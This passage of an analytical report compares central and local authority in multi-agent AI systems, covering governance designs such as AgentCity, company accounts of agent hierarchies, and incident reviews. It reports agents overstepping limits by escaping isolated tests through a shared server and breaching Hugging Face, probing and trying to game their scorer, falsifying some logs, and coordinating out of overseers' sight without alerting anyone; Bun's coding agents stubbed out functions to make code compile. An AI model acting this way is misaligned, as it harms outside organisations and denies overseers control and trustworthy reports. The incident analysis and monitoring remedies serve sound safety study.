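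A simplified system of graduated sanctions for the company's supplier limit shows how this works. The orchestrator, as allocator, grants East €20,000 for the week, but East orders goods worth €26,000. The agent acting as monitor reports the excess, which raises East's sanction level from 0 to 1 and brings a warning. The same report from West would change nothing, because West is not the monitor. A second breach raises the level to 2 and halves East's next allowance, and a third suspends its right to order. If East appeals and an arbiter accepts that the plant was about to run out of cartons, the level falls by one.

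Anyone with the list of events can replay it and reach the same sanction level, which is hard to do when an orchestrator judges each case afresh. But the arbiter cannot use the logic to determine whether the shortage was real.

Rules also nest in these systems. Operational rules govern daily use, collective-choice rules govern how members change the operational ones, and constitutional rules govern who may set the collective-choice rules and how. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis argue that nesting matters because the higher rules stay fixed while members change the lower ones, and because lower rules are easier to change, so members can adapt and still have stable expectations of each other. The company could let the agents vote each month on how to divide the supplier limit, while only headquarters could change the limit or the voting procedure.

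Leaving some rules open to a vote can allow a majority to eliminate a minority. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Constitutional Choice*, simulated a society of two factions that could change the rule on citizenship. When the factions were equal, each won about half of the contests to eliminate the other. When the split was 51 to 49, the larger faction won 90 per cent of the contests under a 60 per cent quorum and 95 per cent under a 66 per cent quorum. All the agents preferred to avoid tyranny, but this did not protect the smaller faction.

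### Societies of language-model agents

In older simulations, programmers decided how agents would respond to a rule. Language models have tendencies of their own, so their behavior can surprise researchers, but the results depend heavily on the model. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies that ran on different vendors' models. Agents in the Gemini society committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 46 a day. The society that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes, but it lasted only seven days because its agents neglected their own survival. A low crime count alone is therefore a poor measure of a society's success.

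The models also differed in how often their agents disagreed. Agents in Claude's society rarely dissented, while agreement on issues in the Gemini and Grok societies was between about 55 and 85 per cent. A society of mixed models had the most disagreement. If the company's four agents share a model and vote unanimously, the vote may therefore reflect the model's tendencies more than the merits of the proposal. The simulation's creators concluded that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures as a foundation. That may be right, but comparing models cannot show whether such an architecture would have prevented the crimes.

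*Internal vs. External*, by Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan, bears more directly on the question of central and local authority because it tests where the rules should come from. It compares rules that agents worked out by deliberation with rules that an outside evolutionary process found for them. The comparison covered 180 runs in three settings: a grid world that required coordination, a repeated public goods game and a market in which agents traded in pairs.

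In a public goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a pot that grows before everyone shares it equally. Suppose four agents have €10 each and the pot doubles. If all contribute, each ends with €20. If one keeps its money, it ends with €25 and the others with €15. Each agent therefore gains by holding back, but if all do, each ends with only €10. A good rule can change this outcome. Evolved rules did significantly better than deliberated ones in the collective-action settings (p < 0.01), but neither kind improved the results of trading in pairs. One plausible reason is that a trader can refuse a bad deal without a rule.

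This result favours a centre that writes rules, but the experiment's conditions suit the centre. An outside search needs a score to maximise, which the designers of a game can supply. To search for the best purchasing rules, headquarters would first have to assign values to a stopped packing line, a breach of the law and a supplier's failure. The regional agents, or the people they work for, may know of costs that the score leaves out. A company could also combine the two sources of rules that the experiment compares, by letting the regions amend rules that a search had produced.

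Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, preregistered two quantitative predictions and tested them on small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Preregistration matters in this field because a simulated society produces so many measurements that some are likely to look impressive by chance.

### AgentCity's separation of powers

AgentCity, a design from April 2026, is one of the most detailed attempts to give agents institutions of their own. It is meant for agents with different owners who work together on the open internet. The design addresses the risk that such a society could plan, carry out and evaluate its own work without any person being able to see the whole. It separates three powers: agents make the working rules, ordinary software enforces them, and people judge disputes.

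The rules are smart contracts, programs on a shared public ledger that run automatically when their conditions are met. People write the foundational contracts and the meta-contracts. The foundational contracts define who may take part and what the society is for, and the meta-contracts set its procedures. Agents cannot change either type and can make only operational contracts, which divide up the work and set the budget, deadline and required quality for each piece.

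To pass an operational contract, an agent first needs five sponsors for its proposal. A regulator agent publishes evidence on past performance, and the members take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. Every voting agent then ranks all the proposals, and at least 60 per cent of members must take part. A program checks whether the winning proposal complies with the constitution, for example whether its budget is too large. Another agent fills in a contract template, and a final check confirms that the contract matches what the members approved.

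Agents then bid for the work. The default score gives a weight of 0.6 to quality, which is the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills match the task, and 0.4 to the share of the budget saved. For example, an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and perfectly matched skills that bids €80 for a €100 task scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A newcomer with equally suitable skills starts with a reputation of 0.5 and would have to bid below €20 to win. The formula favours quality, but it could also make it hard for newcomers to displace established agents. AgentCity therefore caps the share of tasks any one agent can win, though the cap is loose.

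Every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits an owner from whoever created it, and the ledger records the link. Owners deposit money, called a stake, which they can lose if their agent misbehaves. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × stake × share of the stake forfeited > profit from cheating

If the chance of detection is 50 per cent and a detected fraud would lose the owner their entire €10,000 stake, the system deters frauds worth up to €5,000. Deterring a €10,000 payment to a fictitious supplier would require a stake of more than €20,000. High stakes protect the society but exclude small firms. The institution also costs money to run. At the default settings, AgentCity's treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so its managers would have to adjust the settings to keep it solvent.

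### An experiment without results

The designers registered an experiment comparing four versions of the society. One has no rules, one has rules only in the agents' prompts, one enforces them by contract, and the full version adds financial incentives and judgement by simulated people. Each version runs ten times, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Sixty per cent of the agents are cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent adversarial. In round 100, fifteen more adversarial agents join, five of them as a voting bloc. In the same round, twenty of the most reputable agents disappear and a completed project fails its audit. A further experiment varies the population from 50 to 1,000.

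The designers predict that the full version will complete more than 80 per cent of its projects and the version without rules fewer than 40 per cent. The April 2026 paper describes the experiments as in progress and reports no results from them. The designers had not yet chosen the model that would run the agents. Pilots with five agents and mock contracts showed only that the set-up works.

Even a complete success would leave the main claim uncertain. The full version differs from the previous one in its incentives, its judges and the people agents answer to, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of tracing agents to their owners. Ten runs per version are enough to reliably detect only very large differences. The test for collusion is also easy, because the five members of the voting bloc submit identical rankings.

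A more serious limit than any of these is that the people are simulated. The judges in AgentCity's experiment follow fixed decision rules, so they never tire, take bribes or disagree about what a contract meant. Such a simulation can show whether an institution works when everyone behaves as the model assumes, but not how real owners, firms or states would respond. An owner might abandon a stake and register again under another name, a firm might challenge a judgement in court, and a state might refuse to recognise the ledger. Observing those responses would require experiments with real owners and real money.

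### Whether accountable owners make a well-behaved society

AgentCity's central claim is that if each agent is accountable to its human owner, the society as a whole will act as people collectively intend, without rules from a central authority. But an agent can serve its owner at other owners' expense, and the society's rules would have to prevent this. Suppose ten owners each have an agent that can gain €100 for its owner by an action that costs each of the other nine €20. Every agent that acts is perfectly aligned with its owner, but if all ten act, each owner gains €100 and loses €180, and the society is €800 worse off.

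A penalty would fix this if its expected cost exceeded €100, which means a penalty above €400 if the chance of detection is 25 per cent. But the society first needs a rule against the action and a way to detect it, because the chain from agent to owner only ensures that somebody pays. The example shows that accountability alone cannot produce the result, but it does not refute the design of AgentCity, which has both the rule and the monitoring.

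The claim also assumes that most owners act in good faith. Even if they do, they may not hold most of the votes, because each agent has one vote and an owner can run several agents. If 60 reasonable owners run one agent each and 40 unreasonable owners run two each, the 40 hold 80 of the 140 votes. Requiring a stake for each agent makes this expensive, but a rich owner could still afford it. Reasonable owners may also use the same model, and a flaw in that model could change most of the votes at once without any owner intending it.

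Good faith towards the society does not guarantee fairness to a minority either, as the contest over citizenship showed. AgentCity guards against this by preventing agents from changing its constitution. Its most important protections therefore still come from above, and they depend on people outside the society writing the constitution well. AgentCity's designers concede that no defence is left if a majority of agents turn hostile and the human judges also fail.

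All four regional agents trace back to the purchasing company, so an outsider could use the chain of ownership in the ledger to find whom to hold liable for a bad order, but the company would still not know whether the region, the orchestrator or headquarters should have made the decision. The chain would be more useful to the company when a supplier's agent breaks a promise and the company does not know who runs that agent.

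### Competing designs for institutions

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, considers how rules for agents might evolve across the levels of an economy. He uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to separate selection between groups from selection within them:

average w × change in average π = covariance of w and π between groups + average covariance of w and π within groups

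Here π is a trait and w is the number of copies an agent leaves. Suppose a company has two divisions of four agents each. In the first, three agents share their unused supplier allowance and one hoards it. In the second, one shares and three hoard. The company copies agents that perform well, and copies more from the first division because sharing helps everyone there. Each sharer in the first division leaves 6 copies and the hoarder leaves 7. In the second division, the sharer leaves 2 copies and each hoarder leaves 3.

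| | Sharers before | Sharers after |
|---|---|---|
| First division | 75% | 72% |
| Second division | 25% | 18% |
| Whole company | 50% | 56% |

The hoarders' share grows within both divisions, but the sharers' share grows in the company as a whole. The covariance is +0.4375 between the divisions and −0.1875 within them. Dividing their sum, 0.25, by the average of 4.5 copies gives a rise of about 0.056 in the sharers' share. Harré treats principles like Ostrom's as ways of changing the payoffs so that cooperation survives this competition. He also uses separate terms for people and AI agents, since a company may reward them for different things.

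The main objection is that the equation describes a change without explaining it. Harré chose it partly because covariances require no assumptions about causes, but a company needs to know causes to work out which rule would make agents share. The simple form also leaves out changes to the agents themselves. If a company rewrote every agent's instructions overnight, the proportion of cooperative agents would change without any selection.

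Ruan (2026), who also worked on AgentCity, begins *Governance by Design* with four functions a society needs, taken from the sociologist Talcott Parsons: securing resources, pursuing collective goals, coordinating members and preserving values. Values constrain norms, norms constrain political goals, and political goals constrain economic activity, much as a thermostat setting directs a furnace that has far more energy. Crossing the four functions with each other gives sixteen kinds of institution, each with four parts.

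Ruan used the resulting 64 items to assess OpenClaw, software whose users run agents independently across the internet. Ruan's main estimate is that at most 19 per cent of the items, or about twelve, were in place, though the paper's sensitivity range extends to 30 per cent. Ruan considers existing frameworks broadly adequate for systems that one company runs, but insufficient for agents that meet without a common authority. By that reasoning, the purchasing company would need such institutions mainly when its agents deal with strangers.

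Parsons's theory assumes that societies tend towards integration, but some agents may treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. Ruan accepts this objection and presents the scheme as a specification of what a society should have, without promising that agents will comply. The percentage measures only how much of one theory's checklist exists, and nobody has shown that societies with higher scores have less fraud or fewer failures.

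*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worldwide register of agents on a ledger. The scheme would sort agents into four levels of risk. It would ban the riskiest, such as agents for mass surveillance, and require audits and continuous monitoring of those in fields like medicine. Agents at the lowest level could certify themselves. Decentralised courts would settle disputes, and compulsory insurance would pay for harm. The paper does not test the proposal.

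Earlier ledger communities have a discouraging record. Many were decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern through votes and smart contracts. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider reports that DAOs built with the Aragon software have often suffered from gaming, hacking and conflicts between members and those who act for them. Schneider argues that when rules are clear, someone will find a way to break their spirit for private gain. AgentCity takes its system of contract templates from Aragon.

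Schneider nevertheless wants the underlying software to be deterministic, because otherwise whoever administers the servers will gradually gain power. The two points are compatible if the ledger handles only what a program can check and people keep the right to judge the rest. A ledger could prove that the company paid for 1,000 cartons and which agent ordered them. The company would still need a report from someone who had counted the cartons to know whether 1,000 usable ones reached the East plant.

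## Reports from deployed agents and from incidents

AgentCity reports no results, but several companies have deployed hierarchies of agents and published accounts of how they worked. The firms that wrote these accounts also built the systems, and some of them sell those systems. None of them gave the same work to a differently organised team for comparison. They also choose which projects to write about, and they seldom write about those that quietly fail. The accounts are therefore most useful for the problems the firms admit.

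### Lead agents, planners and a chief executive

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool that answers complicated questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the search, sends subagents to carry out different parts of it at the same time, and combines their findings. On the company's own test, a stronger model leading weaker subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than the stronger model working alone.

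Much of that gain may come from extra computing. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

The lead agent had the right to decide how to divide the work, but it was bad at estimating how much work a question needed. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents with vague instructions repeated each other's searches. Anthropic responded by giving the lead agent rules for how many subagents to use and what each instruction should contain. It also let subagents save their findings in files that the lead agent could open, which removes one of the retellings that cause control loss.

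*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), from the company behind the programming tool Cursor, first describes a failed team of agents with equal rank. The agents picked tasks from a shared file and locked it while they used it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting. Without the locks, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then separated planners, which study the code and create tasks, from workers, which each complete a task without consulting the others. In about a week, a team organised this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, though line count is a poor measure of quality. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the workers' changes and resolved conflicts between them, but dropped the role because work piled up there and the workers could settle conflicts themselves. A higher level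 helped this team by dividing the work, but slowed it down when every change had to pass through one agent.

In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic tested a supervisor for Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in the company's office and was too generous to customers. The supervisor was a second agent, which acted as chief executive and controlled spending. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds and store credits rose. Anthropic suspected that the shop's finances improved in spite of the chief executive. A supervisor that approves so many requests leaves most of the real authority with its subordinate. Claudius did better when it had to follow a procedure, such as checking a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

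### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, so the project also advertises Anthropic's model. Bun's account describes about 50 workflows that ran over 11 days. Each workflow was a loop in which one agent wrote or fixed code, two agents looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At one stage, 64 agents worked at once.

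Sumner read samples of the agents' output because there was too much for one engineer to check by hand. The agents made 6,502 commits, or recorded sets of changes, and spending five minutes on each would have taken about 540 hours, twice the length of the project. When Sumner found a recurring fault, he changed the workflow that had produced it and left the repairs to the agents.

This approach depended on checks that worked without him. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The writing and reviewing agents both used Claude, so they may have shared some blind spots, but Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they could be run on the Rust version as well as the Zig one. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to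 23 in two days.

The faults that needed central control involved shared resources and what the goal meant. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began to undo each other's unsaved work, and Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. Instructions were not enough to stop tests from using huge amounts of memory or disk space, so he had the operating system limit what each test could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

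Sumner held the decision rights over the process and the final product, but most of the information about individual faults came from the compiler and the tests. More human approvals would have slowed the project and found few of the faults that the automated checks caught. The purchasing company can copy the arrangement of writers and reviewers more easily than the test suite, because no program can test whether a new supplier will still be delivering in six months.

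Outsiders have confirmed only part of Sumner's account. Sumner reports that Anthropic has shipped the new version of Bun inside Claude Code since June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release, which supports the claim that the new version shipped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the original code had 535,496 lines, but it relies heavily on Sumner's description of how the agents worked. Neither source measures how many bugs remain or what a team of engineers would have achieved with the same budget.

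### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. But about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

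These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own technical report is the main source for what its staff knew and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
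| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
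| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

One team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board about six weeks before the attack of 11 to 13 July, and the on-call responders saw a message board two weeks before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that when it repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the board or understand its importance. The repair fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the server, but within about two days of the restart, agents had found another way to communicate.

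The on-call staff could recommend a stop but seem to have treated the alert as a problem with one test run. The leaders could have taken a wider view but lacked the facts. In the economic models, local managers exaggerate their needs to headquarters, but at OpenAI the information could fail to reach the leaders without anyone misleading them. A central record of odd agent behavior would have helped if someone had been responsible for connecting a message board in May with another in June.

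Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it could see the attack but not who was behind it. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It closed its own systems to the agents on 13 July but had no authority over OpenAI's test. In terms of Reid and colleagues' distinction between settings, OpenAI had designed its safeguards for a singular setting, but the agents carried the problem into another company's systems, and the two firms had no agreed procedure for tracing it.

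The largest drop in the attack came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Hugging Face's decision to shut the agents out did not cause this drop. METR suspects that some external process ended the agents' runs but could not find out which. Because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time, the event provides little evidence about whether removing coordinators is a good way to stop such a group.

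### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's changes after the incident centralise information and, in some cases, give more authority to the people nearest the problem. Automated monitors now read agents' written reasoning and actions across more of its research. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

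On 27 June the run continued because nobody found sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless someone found sufficient reason to continue. If a missed breach does 200 times as much harm as a needless pause, and pausing would prevent that harm, then pausing is better whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 0.5 per cent. Few responders could be confident within half an hour that the chance was lower than that.

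Half an hour can still be too long. By OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the agents' message board on 11 July, only 26 minutes after its internal data was first exposed. The rule would have worked only if an earlier sign of trouble had triggered it. OpenAI says its present monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate comes from its own test, run after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would also have helped only if the responders had decided differently than they did in June.

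OpenAI also plans to define how severe an incident must be before staff escalate it, which teams must take part, and who may pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. These plans suggest that it was unclear before who had this authority. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a given test at once. It needed such tools in July, when it reported shutting down all work with the model family on 23 July but found another copy running six days later.

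### The hierarchy that the agents built

The agents had no coordinator at first, but one soon emerged. According to METR, the agent that started the main message board on 8 July was seeking help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, it gave its notes to a second agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The second agent divided the work into projects and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Recipients passed parts of their work on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with the second agent. Other coordinators became more important once the attack began.

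The group also developed rules. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and vetoed proposals. In one case the owner of a file fell silent, so a teammate announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. In a riskier case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign some of their messages so that others could verify the sender. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

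These conventions resemble the institutions in simulated societies, but no researcher designed them. They mostly protected the group's projects from its own members. In one exception, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the message as manipulative. The agent that objected had also found the first way into Hugging Face's systems, so its restraint was limited.

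Many agents also put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own results, because the others would learn something. METR saw no sign of agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the common work to others. In the model of two divisions, a firm gains when its managers care about the whole firm, but these agents cared about a group that OpenAI had never authorised, and their cooperation made it harder to contain.

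Orders from coordinators explain only part of the participation. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how their tasks would be scored, 25 had been directly assigned, and 21 wanted to help peers. Some agents had more than one reason. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents' central belief about scoring was that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained improperly, but OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks, which Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, describes as a universal cheat. Because of their false belief, they did not use it, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the supposed check. Xie and colleagues' experiment showed how readily agents adopt a false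 claim from a teammate. Here many agents had also read the same paper about the test, so their agreement added little evidence for the belief.

No agent alerted a person. METR's search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening. Some concluded that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few escalated to the message board instead, and one used it to call for urgent containment. They treated a group of peers as an authority, although under OpenAI's chain of command, messages from peers have no authority unless a higher level delegates it.

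A channel for declaring a task impossible might have removed one cause of the trouble. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A regional purchasing agent with no certified supplier and no one to ask is in a similar position. But such a channel would not have been enough on its own, because many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. One refused to take part, but its refusal did not alert anyone.

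### Rival readings of the incident

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more harshly from the same report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

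The combination may have been rare, but its parts were not. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using off-limits tools and information, and that this behavior became more common during one of the main model's training runs. Agents had been improvising message boards since May. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by an investigator in the METR inquiry, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That prediction is a personal judgement that one incident cannot confirm.

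Accounts of the motive differ too. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In its sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives were often hard to separate. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

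Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings are consistent with this. An agent can avoid needless damage and still enter systems it has no right to enter, so a company that checks only whether its agents intend harm will miss this kind of failure.

The most practical disagreement is over whether agents have falsified logs. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to falsify records, but that none affected the logs its scorers and monitors receive. METR found at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which agents had made one action look like another. All were small tests that were easy to spot, and the preparations for them were still visible. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, a record of actions is strong evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. The purchasing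 company should therefore take its payment records from the bank, not from a file that the purchasing agent can edit.

OpenAI argues that its commercial products have safeguards that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its coding agent cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1 per cent of their earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging for customers, but they also show that a developer's internal research can be its least supervised activity, and that the rules it publishes for its products may not apply to its own experiments.

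### Delays at Anthropic and in the Medicare case

Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The first incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Software that one model had published ran on 15 systems.

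Anthropic's staff had the authority to decide how to set up the tests, and the affected organisations had no say. A local check would probably have been the easiest protection. Before each run, someone other than the person who configured it could have confirmed that the targets were simulated and that real ones were out of reach. A similar check at OpenAI might have found the shared server, but not its unknown flaws. OpenAI had a greater need for a central team to connect separate warnings. Both companies relied mainly on isolation and needed a second safeguard for when it failed.

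The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how slowly information can reach an outside authority. The access at issue took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, between 44 and 74 of those days passed before it knew, and another 10 to 40 passed before it told the government. Faster reporting upward would therefore have removed at most about half of the delay, and earlier detection would have removed the rest. The government had the right to decide how to protect the scheme and its users, but it could not do so until someone gave it the facts. More central control inside OpenAI could have shortened both periods if it had brought alerts together sooner and given one person the duty to notify those affected. But requiring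 several executives to approve every notice would have lengthened the second period.

Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role much sooner, a week after the attack ended, partly because it had detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's public announcement with its own records. An organisation that has not noticed an intrusion depends entirely on the developer to find and report it, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

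### Who investigates, and on whose terms

METR's inquiry is much stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI set the inquiry's scope. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text says otherwise.

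The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The evidence on what the agents did is therefore partly independent, but the evidence on who at OpenAI knew about it, and why they let the June run continue, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

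The inquiry also faced the problem of supervising more work than people can read. METR had over a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. METR saw no clear case of lying but could not rule it out. A different model might have read the records somewhat more independently.

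A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and wants the law to require this if companies refuse. Stronger powers would help most with the questions that METR's agreement excluded. Voluntary access may still produce some evidence sooner, since OpenAI supplied more records when METR pointed out gaps in the first set.

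METR has asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A complete log would correct for some of the selection bias in published cases because it would include false alarms. A company could then count how often its on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, and how often they were right to do so.

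## How laws and official frameworks divide authority

METR can ask companies to log incidents, but only a government can compel them to, and more than one government may claim the right to do so. For example, an agent might run on a model from a California developer, buy for a firm in Illinois and deal with a seller in France. Economists and lawyers have different tests for which level of government should make a rule.

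### The decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralisation theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It covers rules and services that affect only the region that chooses them and that a central government could not provide more cheaply. Regions that choose such rules and services for themselves do at least as well as they would under any single level set for all of them, and better if their preferences differ.

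Suppose two regions are deciding how strictly to regulate purchasing agents. One prefers a strictness of 2 and the other prefers 6, and each region's loss is the square of the difference between the rule and its preference. The best uniform rule is 4, under which each region loses 4, for a total of 8. If each region makes its own rule, neither loses anything. If they preferred 3 and 5 instead, the total loss under the uniform rule would be only 2, so a common rule does little harm when regions nearly agree.

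Separate rules can still be worse if one region's choice harms the other. For example, agents from the lenient region might defraud sellers in the strict one. With preferences of 2 and 6, separate rules are better as long as the harm from these spillovers is less than 8. If the harm is greater than 8, the uniform rule is better, provided that it prevents the spillovers.

But a central authority does not have to impose the same rule everywhere. It could set strictness at 2 in one region and 6 in the other, then correct for spillovers. Suppose each extra step of strictness in the lenient region spares its neighbour a harm worth 2, and the first step, from 2 to 3, leaves the lenient region worse off by 1. The lenient region has no reason of its own to take that step, but a well-informed centre would require it. On this view, the theorem is correct but compares local choice with an unusually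 inflexible centre.

But the centre would have to learn what each region wants, and the regions have the same reason to exaggerate as the division managers in Alonso and colleagues' model. A minimum standard requires less information than a separate rule for each region. A floor of 3 would impose a loss of 1 on the lenient region and leave the strict region free to choose 6.

### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a matter belongs to the lowest level able to handle it adequately. The Treaty on European Union applies it wherever the EU shares a power with its member states. In those areas, the EU may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim of a proposed action themselves and the EU could achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

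Oates's theorem compares total costs, while subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on the higher level. If spillovers cost 9, the uniform rule is better by 1 under the theorem. A defender of subsidiarity could reply that the regions are coping and that such a small gain does not justify taking the decision away from them. The principle's weakness is that whoever applies it has wide discretion to decide what "adequately" means. In the EU, the institutions that propose and pass a law judge first whether they should act, although national parliaments can object.

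In the purchasing company, East can choose its own carton supplier but cannot see what all four regions spend with one firm. Under subsidiarity, East would choose the supplier and headquarters would be responsible for the €1 million limit. Applying the principle outside the company requires knowing which level can control which risk.

### What a company can control, and what nobody can

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues identified who could act on each risk. This depended mostly on whether the agents involved had one owner, several owners with agreed rules, or no common authority.

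| Who can act | Examples of risks | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Its agents misread each other, pass on errors or agree on the same mistake; reviewers get too many requests | Standard forms between agents, a check of the final result, different models, a maximum load for each reviewer |
| Several companies under agreed rules | Agents read the same term differently, exhaust a shared resource, keep prices high or make unauthorised deals | Shared definitions, quotas, joint tests, tamper-evident logs, cooling-off periods |
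| No existing actor | Agents have no traceable owner, fake their reputations or spread a failure across many platforms | A trusted identity registry, a stop that works across platforms, monitoring of whole populations of agents |

With simple measures, a company can do a lot to prevent errors by its own agents. In one example from the report, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would make the booking agent stop and ask.

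Some problems remain even with a single owner. Risk assessors usually want a list of everything a new system might do before they approve it, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that this keeps many agents from ever getting past the trial stage. Companies also keep most of their failures to themselves, so each has to discover the same faults on its own.

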